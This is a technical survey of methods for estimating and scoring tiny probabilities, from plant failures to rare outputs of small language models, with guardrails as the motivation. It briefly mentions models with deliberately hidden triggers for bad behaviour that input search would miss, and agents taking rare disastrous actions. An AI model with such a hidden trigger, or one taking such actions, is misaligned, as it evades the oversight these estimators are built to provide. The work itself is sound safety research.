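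More data eventually reduces the influence of the prior, but the number of events matters more than the number of trials. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (Fudenberg, He and Imhof, 2016) studies how much data a Bayesian needs to compare the chances of two rare events. For a broad class of priors, the data are sufficient once the more likely event is expected to occur more than a fixed number of times, however rare both events are. This result can fail if the prior density falls exponentially fast towards zero as the probability approaches zero.

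An engineer may be able to defend only part of a prior, such as 90% confidence that the daily chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider every prior that fits such a belief and find the one that gives the highest posterior predictive probability of catastrophe. In this example, after 10,000 days without a catastrophe, the chance of one on the next day is up to 4.9 in a million by their formula. The worst prior places the remaining 10% of belief near a daily chance of one in 10,000, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that 10,000 days without a catastrophe would still be fairly likely.

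This gives a defensible answer without having to specify the whole prior. But Salako and Muhammad stress that it is conservative only for the claim being assessed, and that a different claim can have a different worst prior. They also cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the result.

### What makes a rare probability identifiable

In principle, a tester could learn every probability in the plant from a long enough log, because even the hidden route fires eventually. Bengio and colleagues prove that a Bayesian reasoner given independent observations converges on the true theory if it gave that theory some prior weight and no two theories make identical predictions. Convergence is slow when the theories' predictions differ very little for a typical observation, as they do for Worlds A and B. A tester therefore needs to know what evidence of the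 risk a log can contain when it is too short to include a catastrophe.

An estimator that knows a mechanism's structure can estimate its risk before it has ever fired. The plant in the earlier example floods when its main pump, backup pump and alarm are all out on the same day. In 10,000 days, each component will be out about 100 times, so an estimator can learn each rate to within about 10%. It can then estimate their product, the one-in-a-million daily risk of a flood, to within about 17%, even though the expected number of floods in that log is only 0.01.

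This works only if the estimator knows the rule for flooding and the components fail independently. The log allows a partial check of independence. Any given pair of components should be out together about once in 10,000 days, so ten such days in that time would suggest a common cause. But a power cut that stops all three components at once on one day in 100,000 would make floods 11 times as likely, and nine logs out of ten would contain no such power cut.

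The log for World A records the earlier steps of the chain that ends in catastrophe, but the chance of the last step remains very uncertain. The ten or so degraded spells are enough to estimate the chance of becoming degraded to within about a third. But the log contains only about 11 degraded days. If none of them ends in failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failing on a degraded day is 24%, more than 200 times the true value of 0.1%.

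Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, describe the same problem with underwater robots, which they also model with a Markov chain. Operators can collect plenty of data on moves between normal and unsafe states, but the chance of going from an unsafe state to a catastrophe may be between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. They add that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophe, which makes the old failure data obsolete, so in practice the record for the current design contains no catastrophes. They consider any standard family of priors questionable for the move from unsafe state to catastrophe, and use a conservative method of the kind that Salako and Muhammad later extended.

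Logs can help estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened if it shares a parameter with events that have. Suppose a degraded plant fails when its relief valve sticks, which happens with probability 0.001, and operators also test the valve once every normal day, when sticking does no harm. The 10,000 days of logs will then contain about ten stuck valves and about ten degraded spells, enough to estimate the risk of catastrophe to within about 45% of the true value. This estimate depends on the valve sticking equally often in tests and in a degraded plant, and 11 degraded days are far too few to check that.

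Risk analysts use data on near-accidents to estimate the risk of real accidents. Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan (2014) did this for offshore blowouts, combining data on events such as leaks with an event tree, which sets out the steps leading to an accident. They used a hierarchical model, which estimates each group's rate partly from data on related groups without assuming that the rates are identical. Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) took a similar approach to oil spills in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*.

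The gains from related data can be modest. *Improving the precision of estimates of the frequency of rare events* estimated how often an insect-eating plant catches wasps. Simple counting gave a relative error of 70%. Dividing the observations into more uniform groups reduced this to 62%, and a regression on related measurements reduced it to 55%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for precursors in reports from every American reactor. When something goes wrong, its analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already failed. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives a probability of 4 in a million for a loss of outside power at a Texas reactor in July 2024. The programme counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, most of them events or faults that raised the chance of core damage by at least about one in a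 million. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, so the total depends heavily on what the analysts assumed about the further steps that could have led from those two events to core damage but never happened. The total also leaves out any route to core damage that has had no precursors.

World B's hidden route has the same problem. It passes through no earlier state and shares no parameter with anything in the log, so the estimator cannot calculate its probability from the log. Aguilar Martín proves a stronger result for deterministic rules such as the one missing from the chess-like game. If the sample never triggers the rule, models with and without it make identical predictions for every sampled input. No score based only on those predictions can distinguish the models, whatever the learning method, so any preference for the correct one must come from a prior or a written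 specification.

When Aguilar Martín gave the language models the complete rulebook, all 20 programs passed the acceptance check. But in the ten samples where the omitted rule decided a game, none of the programs passed, and extra examples of the rule in action did not lead the models to recover it. An estimator may therefore fail to learn something that its data identify, although models from the same family usually did recover a missing rule from examples in simpler physical worlds, such as a cart that runs into a wall.

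Whether the data can identify a mechanism also depends on which hypotheses the estimator allows. In another of Aguilar Martín's worlds, an object moves around a plane and freezes on reaching the edge of a hidden circular patch. With an estimator restricted to circles, the most informative samples fixed the patch's centre and radius to within 0.1 in 18 of 20 cases. If the estimator allows any shape, the smallest convex region containing the observed contact points fits the data as well as the circle does in all 20.

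Before testing any estimator, the builder can check how much the data reveal by calculating how strongly a typical record favours the true world over its closest dangerous or harmless alternative. For Worlds A and B, a typical record favours the true world by a factor of 1.1, so a single test on that pair would mostly reveal the estimator's prior.

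## How errors in tiny probabilities are scored

People usually score forecasters against what happened. Until a rare catastrophe happens, this favours estimates of its probability that are too low. Suppose the true chance is one in a million per trial, and we compare an accurate estimate with an estimate of one in ten million. The logarithmic score penalises an estimate of q by −ln(1 − q) for each trial without a catastrophe and by −ln q for each trial with one. After 100,000 trials without a catastrophe, the accurate estimate has a total penalty of 0.1 and the low one only 0.01. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in 100,000 trials is 90%, so the low estimate will probably be ahead at that point. The first catastrophe would add ln 10, or about 2.3, more to the low estimate's penalty than to the accurate one's, and put it behind.

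A builder who knows the true probability p of an event can score any estimate q, even if the event never occurs. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines a divergence as the expected score of a report minus the expected score of the best possible report. The builder can calculate this divergence from p and q alone, but the tester still has to decide how heavily to penalize each error.

### Squared error and logarithmic error

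Squared error, (p − q)², is a poor choice for scoring estimates of tiny probabilities. If the true chance of an event is one in a million, an estimate of zero gives a squared error of only 10⁻¹², and so does an estimate of two in a million. A 10% error on an event with a chance of one in 100,000 gives the same score. If a test covers events of very different rarity, the average score depends almost entirely on the most common ones.

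A less obvious problem with the logarithmic score is that it penalizes overestimating a small probability more than underestimating it by the same factor. When the true probability p and the estimate q are both small, the score's divergence is close to p·ln(p/q) + q − p. The divergence is therefore about 1.4p for a tenfold underestimate and about 6.7p for a tenfold overestimate, which is nearly five times as large.

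Many researchers instead use the logarithmic error from the first section, ln q − ln p, or its square, which is 21.2 for a hundredfold error in either direction. However, plain simulation usually gives an estimate of zero for a very rare event, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The tester then has to replace the zero with some small number, and that number largely determines the score.

*Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven methods on ten problems with known probabilities. One event had a probability of 2.15 × 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling with 500,000 draws, which would find such an event in about one run in 1,000, got a logarithmic error of 11.33. Replacing an estimate of zero with 10⁻²⁰ and measuring the error in powers of ten gives the same figure. With 10⁻¹² as the replacement, the error would have been 3.33. Where a method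 failed altogether, the results show a dash instead of a score.

### The Itakura–Saito loss and proper scores

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech processing:

L(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero when q = p and depends only on the ratio p/q. For a hundredfold underestimate, p/q is 100, and the loss is 100 − 4.6 − 1, or about 94. For a hundredfold overestimate, p/q is 0.01, and the loss is 0.01 + 4.6 − 1, or about 3.6. The loss is therefore much larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero.

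Wu and Hilton also chose this loss because it is proper, which means that an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. Take the ideal reasoner from the previous section, whose mean estimate for the two plants after a quiet log was 5.9 in a million. The parts of its expected Itakura–Saito loss that depend on the report are

E[p]/q + ln q

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = E[p], the mean. Under squared logarithmic error, the best report is the exponential of the average logarithm, which here is 3.3 in a million. A reasoner that wanted a good score would have to report little more than half of the risk it believed in. Wu and Hilton also reported results under squared logarithmic error, as a check, while acknowledging that it isn't proper.

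A proper score can treat errors in the two directions differently, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that its divergence need not be symmetric. However, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that a measure of distance between two probabilities comes from a proper score if and only if it is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangent lines.

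### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu proposed a family of these divergences, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, which gives a finite score to an estimate of zero. With p for the truth and q for the estimate, it is

B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = q

This integral can be interpreted using a guardrail that blocks an action when the estimate q is above a threshold t. If a catastrophe does 1 unit of harm and blocking the action does t units, allowing the action does p units on average, so the guardrail should block it when p is above t. Relying on q leads to the wrong choice only if t lies between p and q, and the mistake then adds |t − p| units of harm on average. The integral sums this added harm over all thresholds, weighting each by (t + ε)^(−α).

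A larger α gives more weight to guardrails with very low thresholds, which penalizes underestimates more heavily. When ε is zero, α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive the same loss. The table shows the loss for several errors with ε = 0, scaled to depend only on the ratio of estimate to truth.

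| Error | Squared log error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times too low | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 2 times too high | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10 times too low | 5.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 10 times too high | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 100 times too low | 21.2 | 16.2 | 94.4 | 4,900 |
| 100 times too high | 21.2 | 16.2 | 3.6 | 0.49 |

The small positive number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero by capping the factor t^(−α) at ε^(−α). Without it, the factor would grow without limit as t approaches zero, and for α of 1 or more the integral down to zero would be infinite. At α = 2, the loss for an estimate of zero is p/ε − ln(1 + p/ε), where p is the true chance. Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ in that case, so the loss is about 3,000 if the true chance is one in a billion and about three million if it is one in a million.

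By choosing ε, the tester therefore still sets the penalty for an estimate of zero, much as with the replacement value in a logarithmic error. Making ε ten times larger cuts that penalty to about a tenth. But the tester has to state ε openly, and the loss remains proper. Too large an ε would also distort the scores of nonzero estimates, so Parulekar and Liu suggest setting it to 1% of the smallest true probability divided by the largest error factor of interest. If the smallest probability is one in a billion and the errors of interest are up to a thousandfold, ε is 10⁻¹⁴. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, their two main comparisons held over almost the whole range, but the losses of methods that often returned zero fell steeply as ε grew.

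The third parameter, γ, applies when the tester averages over many events. Without a correction, the loss from a tenfold error is proportional to p^(2−α), so it differs between common and rare events. Parulekar and Liu multiply each event's loss by p^(α−2−γ). With γ = 0, this cancels the effect of rarity almost completely. With γ = 1, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much, so a one-in-a-billion event has 10,000 times the weight of a one-in-100,000 event. This is risky if the reference values come from simulation, because those values are noisiest for the rarest events.

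The loss for a single event is proper for any α and ε. The derivative of the integral with respect to q is (q − p)(q + ε)^(−α), and its average over the estimator's beliefs about p is zero exactly when q is the mean of those beliefs. Parulekar and Liu argue that the weighted average is also proper, because the weights don't depend on the estimates and the total is lowest when every estimate equals the truth. That is correct, but squared logarithmic error, which they classify as improper, also has its minimum at the truth.

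The weights depend on the true probability, which causes problems when the estimator is unsure of it. For the two plants, the estimator's mean belief is 5.9 in a million, but its expected weighted loss is lowest at a report of 3.3 in a million with α = 1.5 and γ = 0, and at 10.1 in a million with α = 3 and γ = 0. The weight drops out only if γ = α − 2, as in the Itakura–Saito loss, where α = 2 and γ = 0. A tester who draws many worlds from a prior should use values that meet this condition, or the score will favour estimators that report something other than their mean belief.

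### Correcting the estimates before scoring them

Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros differently, by replacing each output x of a method with a·xᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimize the Itakura–Saito loss, separately for each method and input distribution. The constant b turns zeros into small positive numbers, and a and c shift and stretch the rest on a logarithmic scale. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token using a correction fitted to the others.

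Parulekar and Liu object that this correction needs the true probabilities, which nobody would have when using the method in practice. It can also remove the errors that a safety test should find. A method that always reported one-tenth of the true probability would have an Itakura–Saito loss of 6.7 on every event, but the fit would set a to 10 and reduce the loss to zero. Leaving out one token would not prevent this, since the other tokens all need the same correction. If a method always returned zero, the fit would replace its estimates with a sensible constant, and in Wu and Hilton's results the best constant had an average loss of only about 2.5 to 2.6.

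Wu and Hilton's fit makes sense for measuring how much information a method's outputs contain about which events are rarer. It doesn't show whether the outputs are accurate as probabilities, which a guardrail needs them to be. Parulekar and Liu's score also uses the true probabilities, to choose ε and the weights, but it leaves the estimates unchanged.

With the correction, methods that search for inputs causing the rare output did better on average than one that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw outputs, after also fixing a bug in the extrapolation method, and found the opposite. It would be fairer for the tester to choose the correction using only events common enough to measure by ordinary sampling, before looking at the rare ones. The correction would then be part of the estimator, and the test would show whether it still worked for rare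 events.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

The ranking of two estimators can reverse even when the tester scores their raw outputs. Suppose one estimator always reports ten times the true probability, while the other reports the true probability for nine events out of ten and one hundredth of it for the tenth. With ε = 0 and γ = 0, their average losses are as follows.

| Score | Always 10 times too high | 100 times too low on one event in ten |
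|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| α = 3 | 0.41 | 490 |

The second estimator wins under the two scores that penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, but loses under the other two. Similarly, once underestimates were penalized more heavily, Parulekar and Liu's own method lost to one that tends to overestimate.

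Neither ranking is wrong, because each score depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. The estimator that is always too high may be the better choice if blocking a safe action does little harm and a catastrophe is irreversible, but it may be worse if it makes the guardrail block so many safe actions that people switch it off. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

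Values of α above 2 are too lenient towards overestimates for most purposes, because the scaled penalty for an overestimate can't exceed 1/((α − 1)(α − 2)). At α = 3 this limit is 0.5, which is also the penalty for an estimate at half the true value. An estimator that gave every action a catastrophe probability of 1 would then score no worse than one that was always too low by a factor of two. At α = 6, it would score no worse than one that was always 20% too low. A tester who wants to penalise underestimates this severely should include "catastrophe is certain" as a baseline, and reject any estimator that doesn't beat it.

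If the guardrail's threshold is already fixed, the tester can also count its wrong decisions. With a threshold of one in a million, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a true chance of 10⁻⁸ has an Itakura–Saito loss of 94 but leads to the right decision, because both numbers are below the threshold. An estimate of 0.9 in a million for a true chance of two in a million has a loss of only 0.42, but it causes the guardrail to allow a dangerous action. This count doesn't measure how the estimator would perform at a different threshold.

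### Scoring stated uncertainty

An estimator may report a range as well as a single number, for example a 95% interval for the daily chance of catastrophe. The builder can check how often such intervals contain the true probability, called their coverage. Across 1,000 independent worlds, about 950 of the intervals should contain it, with a standard deviation of about 7. This check requires knowing the true probability in each world, which can't be determined from outcomes alone.

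Coverage is easy to achieve with intervals that are too wide to be useful. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 contains every probability. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) compared a new method with simply asking an existing method for 96% coverage instead of 80%. Both methods met the stronger requirement, but the existing method's intervals were extremely wide. Testers therefore usually report width alongside coverage. For tiny probabilities, width should mean the ratio of the upper end to the lower, because the difference between them would make almost any interval near zero look narrow.

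Reporting both coverage and average width doesn't prevent gaming. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a "Prejudicial Trick" that shortens intervals on average without reducing coverage. The method gives an empty interval, which tells the recipient nothing, in some randomly chosen cases and a slightly wider interval in the rest. Suppose 2% of the intervals are empty and the rest have 96.9% coverage. Overall coverage is still 95%, and the average width falls if the wider intervals are less than 2% wider than the original ones.

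Average coverage can also hide failures in the most dangerous worlds. Suppose 950 of the builder's plants are World A, with a risk of 1.1 in a million, and 50 are World B, which has the hidden route to catastrophe and ten times the risk. An estimator that always reports an interval from 1.0 to 1.2 in a million has a very narrow interval and exactly 95% coverage, but it misses the true risk for every World B plant.

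*On the relationship between prediction intervals, tests of sharp nulls and inference* (2025) gives an example of the same problem in estimating the effect of a treatment. The true effect follows a standard normal distribution, the observed outcome is twice the effect, and the interval extends 1.96 on either side of the outcome. The interval contains the true effect exactly when that effect lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so coverage is 95% on average but zero for effects outside that range.

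A proper score for intervals removes much of the incentive to do this. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that such a score gives forecasters no reason to misstate the range they believe in. The standard score for a 95% interval is its width plus, if the interval misses the truth, 40 times the distance by which it misses. The tester can measure both the width and the miss in powers of ten, because taking logarithms doesn't change which values lie at a given percentile of the estimator's beliefs.

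On the 1,000 plants, the narrow interval has a width of 0.08 and misses each World B plant by 0.97. Its average score is 0.08 + 0.05 × 40 × 0.97, or about 2.0. An interval from 1.0 to 12 in a million contains the true probability for every plant and scores about 1.1, which is better because lower scores are better. The builder also knows which plants are World B and can report coverage for them separately, which is zero for the narrow interval.

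## Testing the inference method when the world model is given

A tester can isolate inference error by giving the estimator the true world model. A trained neural network is a convenient world for this, because anyone can copy it exactly and run it as often as their compute allows. Most methods that researchers have tested on small language models build on two older techniques, importance sampling and multilevel splitting.

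### Making a rare event common

Importance sampling simulates an altered world in which the catastrophe is common and then corrects for the alteration. For the plant with two pumps and an alarm, suppose the simulation has each component out of service on 50% of days instead of 1%, so that one simulated day in eight has a flood. Floods are (0.01/0.5)³ times as likely in the real plant, so each simulated flood counts as 8 × 10⁻⁶ of a flood, and the average is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. About 700 simulated days give 10% precision, compared with 100 million for plain counting. In general, each simulated history x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability in the real world and q is its probability in the altered one. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered world can produce every history that leads to the catastrophe.

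Multilevel splitting breaks the rare event into steps that are each fairly common. In the daily plant with a degraded state, 100,000 simulated normal days produce about 100 degraded spells, and 90,000 runs started from the degraded state produce about 100 failures. Multiplying the two fractions gives the chance of catastrophe to within about 14%. Plain counting would need 45 million normal days for the same accuracy. If the world has no natural stages, the method scores each simulation by how close it is to the catastrophe. It discards simulations that score below a cutoff, replaces them with copies of the others, and randomly changes the copies without letting any score fall below the cutoff. It then raises the cutoff and repeats until the surviving simulations reach the catastrophe. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round.

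### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton set the task that most of this work starts from. They used three transformers (the type of neural network behind modern language models) with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They tested these on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or common English words, with every token drawn independently. The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Each method gets about 65,536 runs to estimate how often the model outputs a target token. With that many runs, plain sampling would find on average less than one example of even the most common target, which has a probability of one in 100,000.

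They tried two forms of importance sampling, both of which search for inputs that produce the target. The simpler one keeps the input tokens independent but changes how often each one appears. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token, at each position, raises the target's score (its logit). It then makes the tokens that raise the score more common, draws a new batch of inputs, and repeats this 256 times. This method misses the effects of combinations, such as when a target scores highly only if two input tokens match.

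The second form, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, can find combinations of tokens because it takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new input by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on inputs where the target's score is high. Both forms then reweight the inputs they find by p(x)/q(x).

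Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find a single input that produces the target. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the final activation each time. This is the list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates its output scores.
2. Rescale the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. This is called whitening.
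3. Find the smallest whitened activation that would put the target token on top, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into the part along that direction and the remainder.
5. Pair every first part with every remainder, and report the fraction of pairs that would put the target on top.

The pairing turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and sorting the first parts lets QLD count the successes without checking every pair. In the best case, where both parts contribute equally to the event, QLD needs only about 1/√p samples for an event of probability p, instead of 1/p. If the event depends on only one part, the pairing doesn't help.

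The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent, and whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Real inputs that push an activation far in one direction may also change the remainder in a way that blocks the target, but QLD would still pair the extreme first part with ordinary remainders. More samples can't remove an error caused by a false assumption. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its results improved and then levelled off, still worse than those of the search methods.

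The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss, after the correction fitted to the true probabilities. "Best constant" means giving every target the same estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

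The random walk did best on the larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to those models responding more to combinations of tokens. The difference was largest for prompts such as "A for American R for Return". These prompts end with a random letter and "for", so the natural continuation depends on matching that letter to an earlier one. On the four-layer model, the random walk's loss for these prompts was 0.55, compared with 2.30 for the independent method. The independent method did better on Spanish text. None of these methods was accurate. An average loss of 1.48 corresponds to estimates that are always 3.8 times too low, or always 11 times too high.

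Despite QLD's results, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for examples. They imagine a model that turns its input into a scrambled code, the SHA-256 hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but we can easily estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. A search could fail in the same way on a model with a deliberately hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

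### Splitting applied to activations

Parulekar and Liu ran the same methods on the same task without correcting the outputs. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets because they found no input that produced them. Importance sampling can often return zero and still be right on average. For example, a method that returns zero in 99 of 100 runs and 100 times the true probability in the other run is unbiased, but almost all of its estimates are useless.

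Their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies splitting to the final activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event happens when the score reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs. Each round, it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them to restore the population, and moves each copy 900 steps without letting its score fall below that group's cutoff. Because each round keeps 40%, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

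The copies must move in a way that reflects how common different activations are. Nobody has a formula for that distribution, so Parulekar and Liu approximate it. After whitening, they treat the 512 coordinates as independent and give each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The table gives the average of their shifted-power loss at α = 1.5 (symmetric) and α = 2 (harsher on underestimates).

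| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model at α = 1.5 almost entirely because of the hexadecimal inputs, where GA-AMLS's loss was 273. Over the other seven kinds of input, its loss averaged 19, compared with 52 for QLD. Its advantage was greatest for the rarest targets, where QLD's overestimates were largest. For targets with probabilities above roughly one in two million, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models. At α = 2, QLD did better on all three models.

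Even the best result in the table is poor in absolute terms. At α = 1.5, a loss of 17.3 is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110. The average depends heavily on the worst estimates, so many estimates were better than that. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

### The bias from the fitted distribution

Ideal splitting is unbiased only with respect to the distribution it samples from, so GA-AMLS estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution. If that distribution makes extreme activations too rare or too common, the estimate will be wrong however long the method runs. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible input.

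The choice of tail can change an estimate by a factor of about a million. The chance of exceeding 6 is about one in a billion for a standard normal variable, but about one in 1,000 for a Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom. Data from ordinary inputs mostly fall in the middle of the distribution, where the two curves look similar.

Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, counting how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. A normal distribution gave 11 such estimates. A Student-t distribution gave six with ten degrees of freedom, one with their usual five, and none with three, the heaviest tail they tried. The choice of distribution made little difference for two other kinds of input. They also tried a Student-t distribution in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together, and this removed the one failure seen with five degrees of freedom.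 An improvement on one target out of 12 is weak evidence that this version is better, but the effect of tail thickness is hard to dismiss.

The usual checks on the sampler showed no problems. The copies accepted new positions at close to the intended rate, and successive scores became nearly independent within a few dozen steps, far fewer than the 900 available. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates five times for each of 264 targets, the repeats typically agreed to within about 25%. Yet the typical error across targets ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the inputs. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors. Agreement between runs would therefore have made an engineer far too confident in GA-AMLS.

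So giving an estimator the exact world model doesn't guarantee that its inference method will use it. GA-AMLS and QLD both replace part of that model with something easier to calculate, and most of their error seems to come from that replacement.

### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues estimate a different probability, because they keep the prompt fixed and the randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens. This probability is closer to the risk from a deployed AI agent, which might take a disastrous series of actions by chance even without a malicious prompt.

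Their method, Iterative Unalignment, is importance sampling with an altered copy of the language model as the altered world. It goes as follows:

1. Add a small set of trainable adjustments to a copy of the model's weights.
2. Sample 128 outputs from the copy.
3. Change the adjustments to increase a surrogate, which is a quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For the appearance of one token, the surrogate is the average log-probability that the copy gives that token at each step. A penalty discourages the copy from departing too far from the original model's next-token probabilities.
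4. Make the penalty stronger if the importance weights become too uneven, and weaker if they are more even than necessary. Then return to step 2, for 300 rounds in all.
5. Freeze the copy, draw new outputs from it, and average the weights of those that contain the event, counting the rest as zero.

The surrogate matters because the event itself gives almost no guidance at first. If none of the 128 outputs contains the event, simply counting events doesn't show which way to change the weights. The penalty matters because the copy could otherwise learn one easy way of producing the event and neglect the others. For N outputs, the relative variance of the estimate is

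(1 − r)/(rN) + D/(rN)

where r is how often the copy produces the event, and D measures how unevenly it has amplified the different outputs that contain it. In the flooding plant, every simulated flood had the same weight, so D was zero. A language model can produce a token after a huge number of different openings, and the ideal copy would make all of them more likely by the same factor.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. The table shows how many outputs each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. Its first three rows are averages over ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

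| Event | Model and output length | Plain sampling | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token appears | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87.3 million | 349 |
| One token appears | GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92.4 million | 1,103 |
| One token appears | Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 |
| Three tokens in a set order (1.25 × 10⁻⁶) | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 2.4 million | 1,152 |
| Three tokens in any order (3.72 × 10⁻⁶) | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 805,000 | 4,096 |

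The plain-sampling column follows from the rule of three, because a single event is enough to give an estimate within a factor of ten.

Training the altered copy takes compute, which reduces these savings. With training included, the average saving for the GPT-2 events in the first two rows was about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens and 950-fold at 50. For three tokens, it was 35-fold in a set order and 11-fold in any order. For a three-token sequence that already occurred once in about 400 outputs, Iterative Unalignment used nearly 60 times as much compute as plain sampling. The method is worthwhile only for events rare enough to justify the training.

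With 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical GPT-2 token event with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 15. That would be enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. The method also worked for text that a classifier rates as profane. For one threshold on GPT-2, it needed 64 outputs instead of about 35,000. Another method, which takes a random walk through possible outputs, recorded no events when the probability was below about 10⁻⁵, even with 38% more computation.

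The choice of error measure also affects Yang and colleagues' comparison. Under relative squared error, an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate 100 times the true probability has an error of 9,801. The worst estimates were for an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. They were widely scattered and mostly too low, but under relative squared error they seemed to improve the most on plain sampling. Yang and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of the logarithmic error.

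These are the best results so far on rare outputs, but the test favored the method considerably. The tester knew which tokens defined each event, so writing a surrogate was easy. For an event such as an agent deleting important files, someone would have to devise a surrogate. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition, such as the agent issuing any delete command, and report preliminary evidence that errors grow as the surrogate covers more outputs that aren't part of the event. Omitting some of the ways the event can happen is more dangerous, because the penalty can't restore them.

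### Checking inference over many hypotheses

Each of these tests used a single network with no unknown parameters. A Bayesian world model contains many hypotheses, and the inference method must estimate how plausible each one is given the data before averaging their predictions. For most such models, nobody can calculate the exact answer to check the result against.

Simulation-based calibration checks the method without that answer. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The tester draws one hypothesis from the prior, simulates data from it, and gives the data to the inference method, which returns, say, 99 draws from its estimate of the posterior. The tester then picks a quantity, such as a pump's failure rate, and ranks its true value by counting how many of the 99 draws fall below it.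 If the inference is exact, the true value and the draws all come from the same distribution given the data, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. Over 1,000 repetitions, a histogram of the ranks should be roughly flat. If the true value ranks near the top or the bottom too often, the method's posterior is too narrow.

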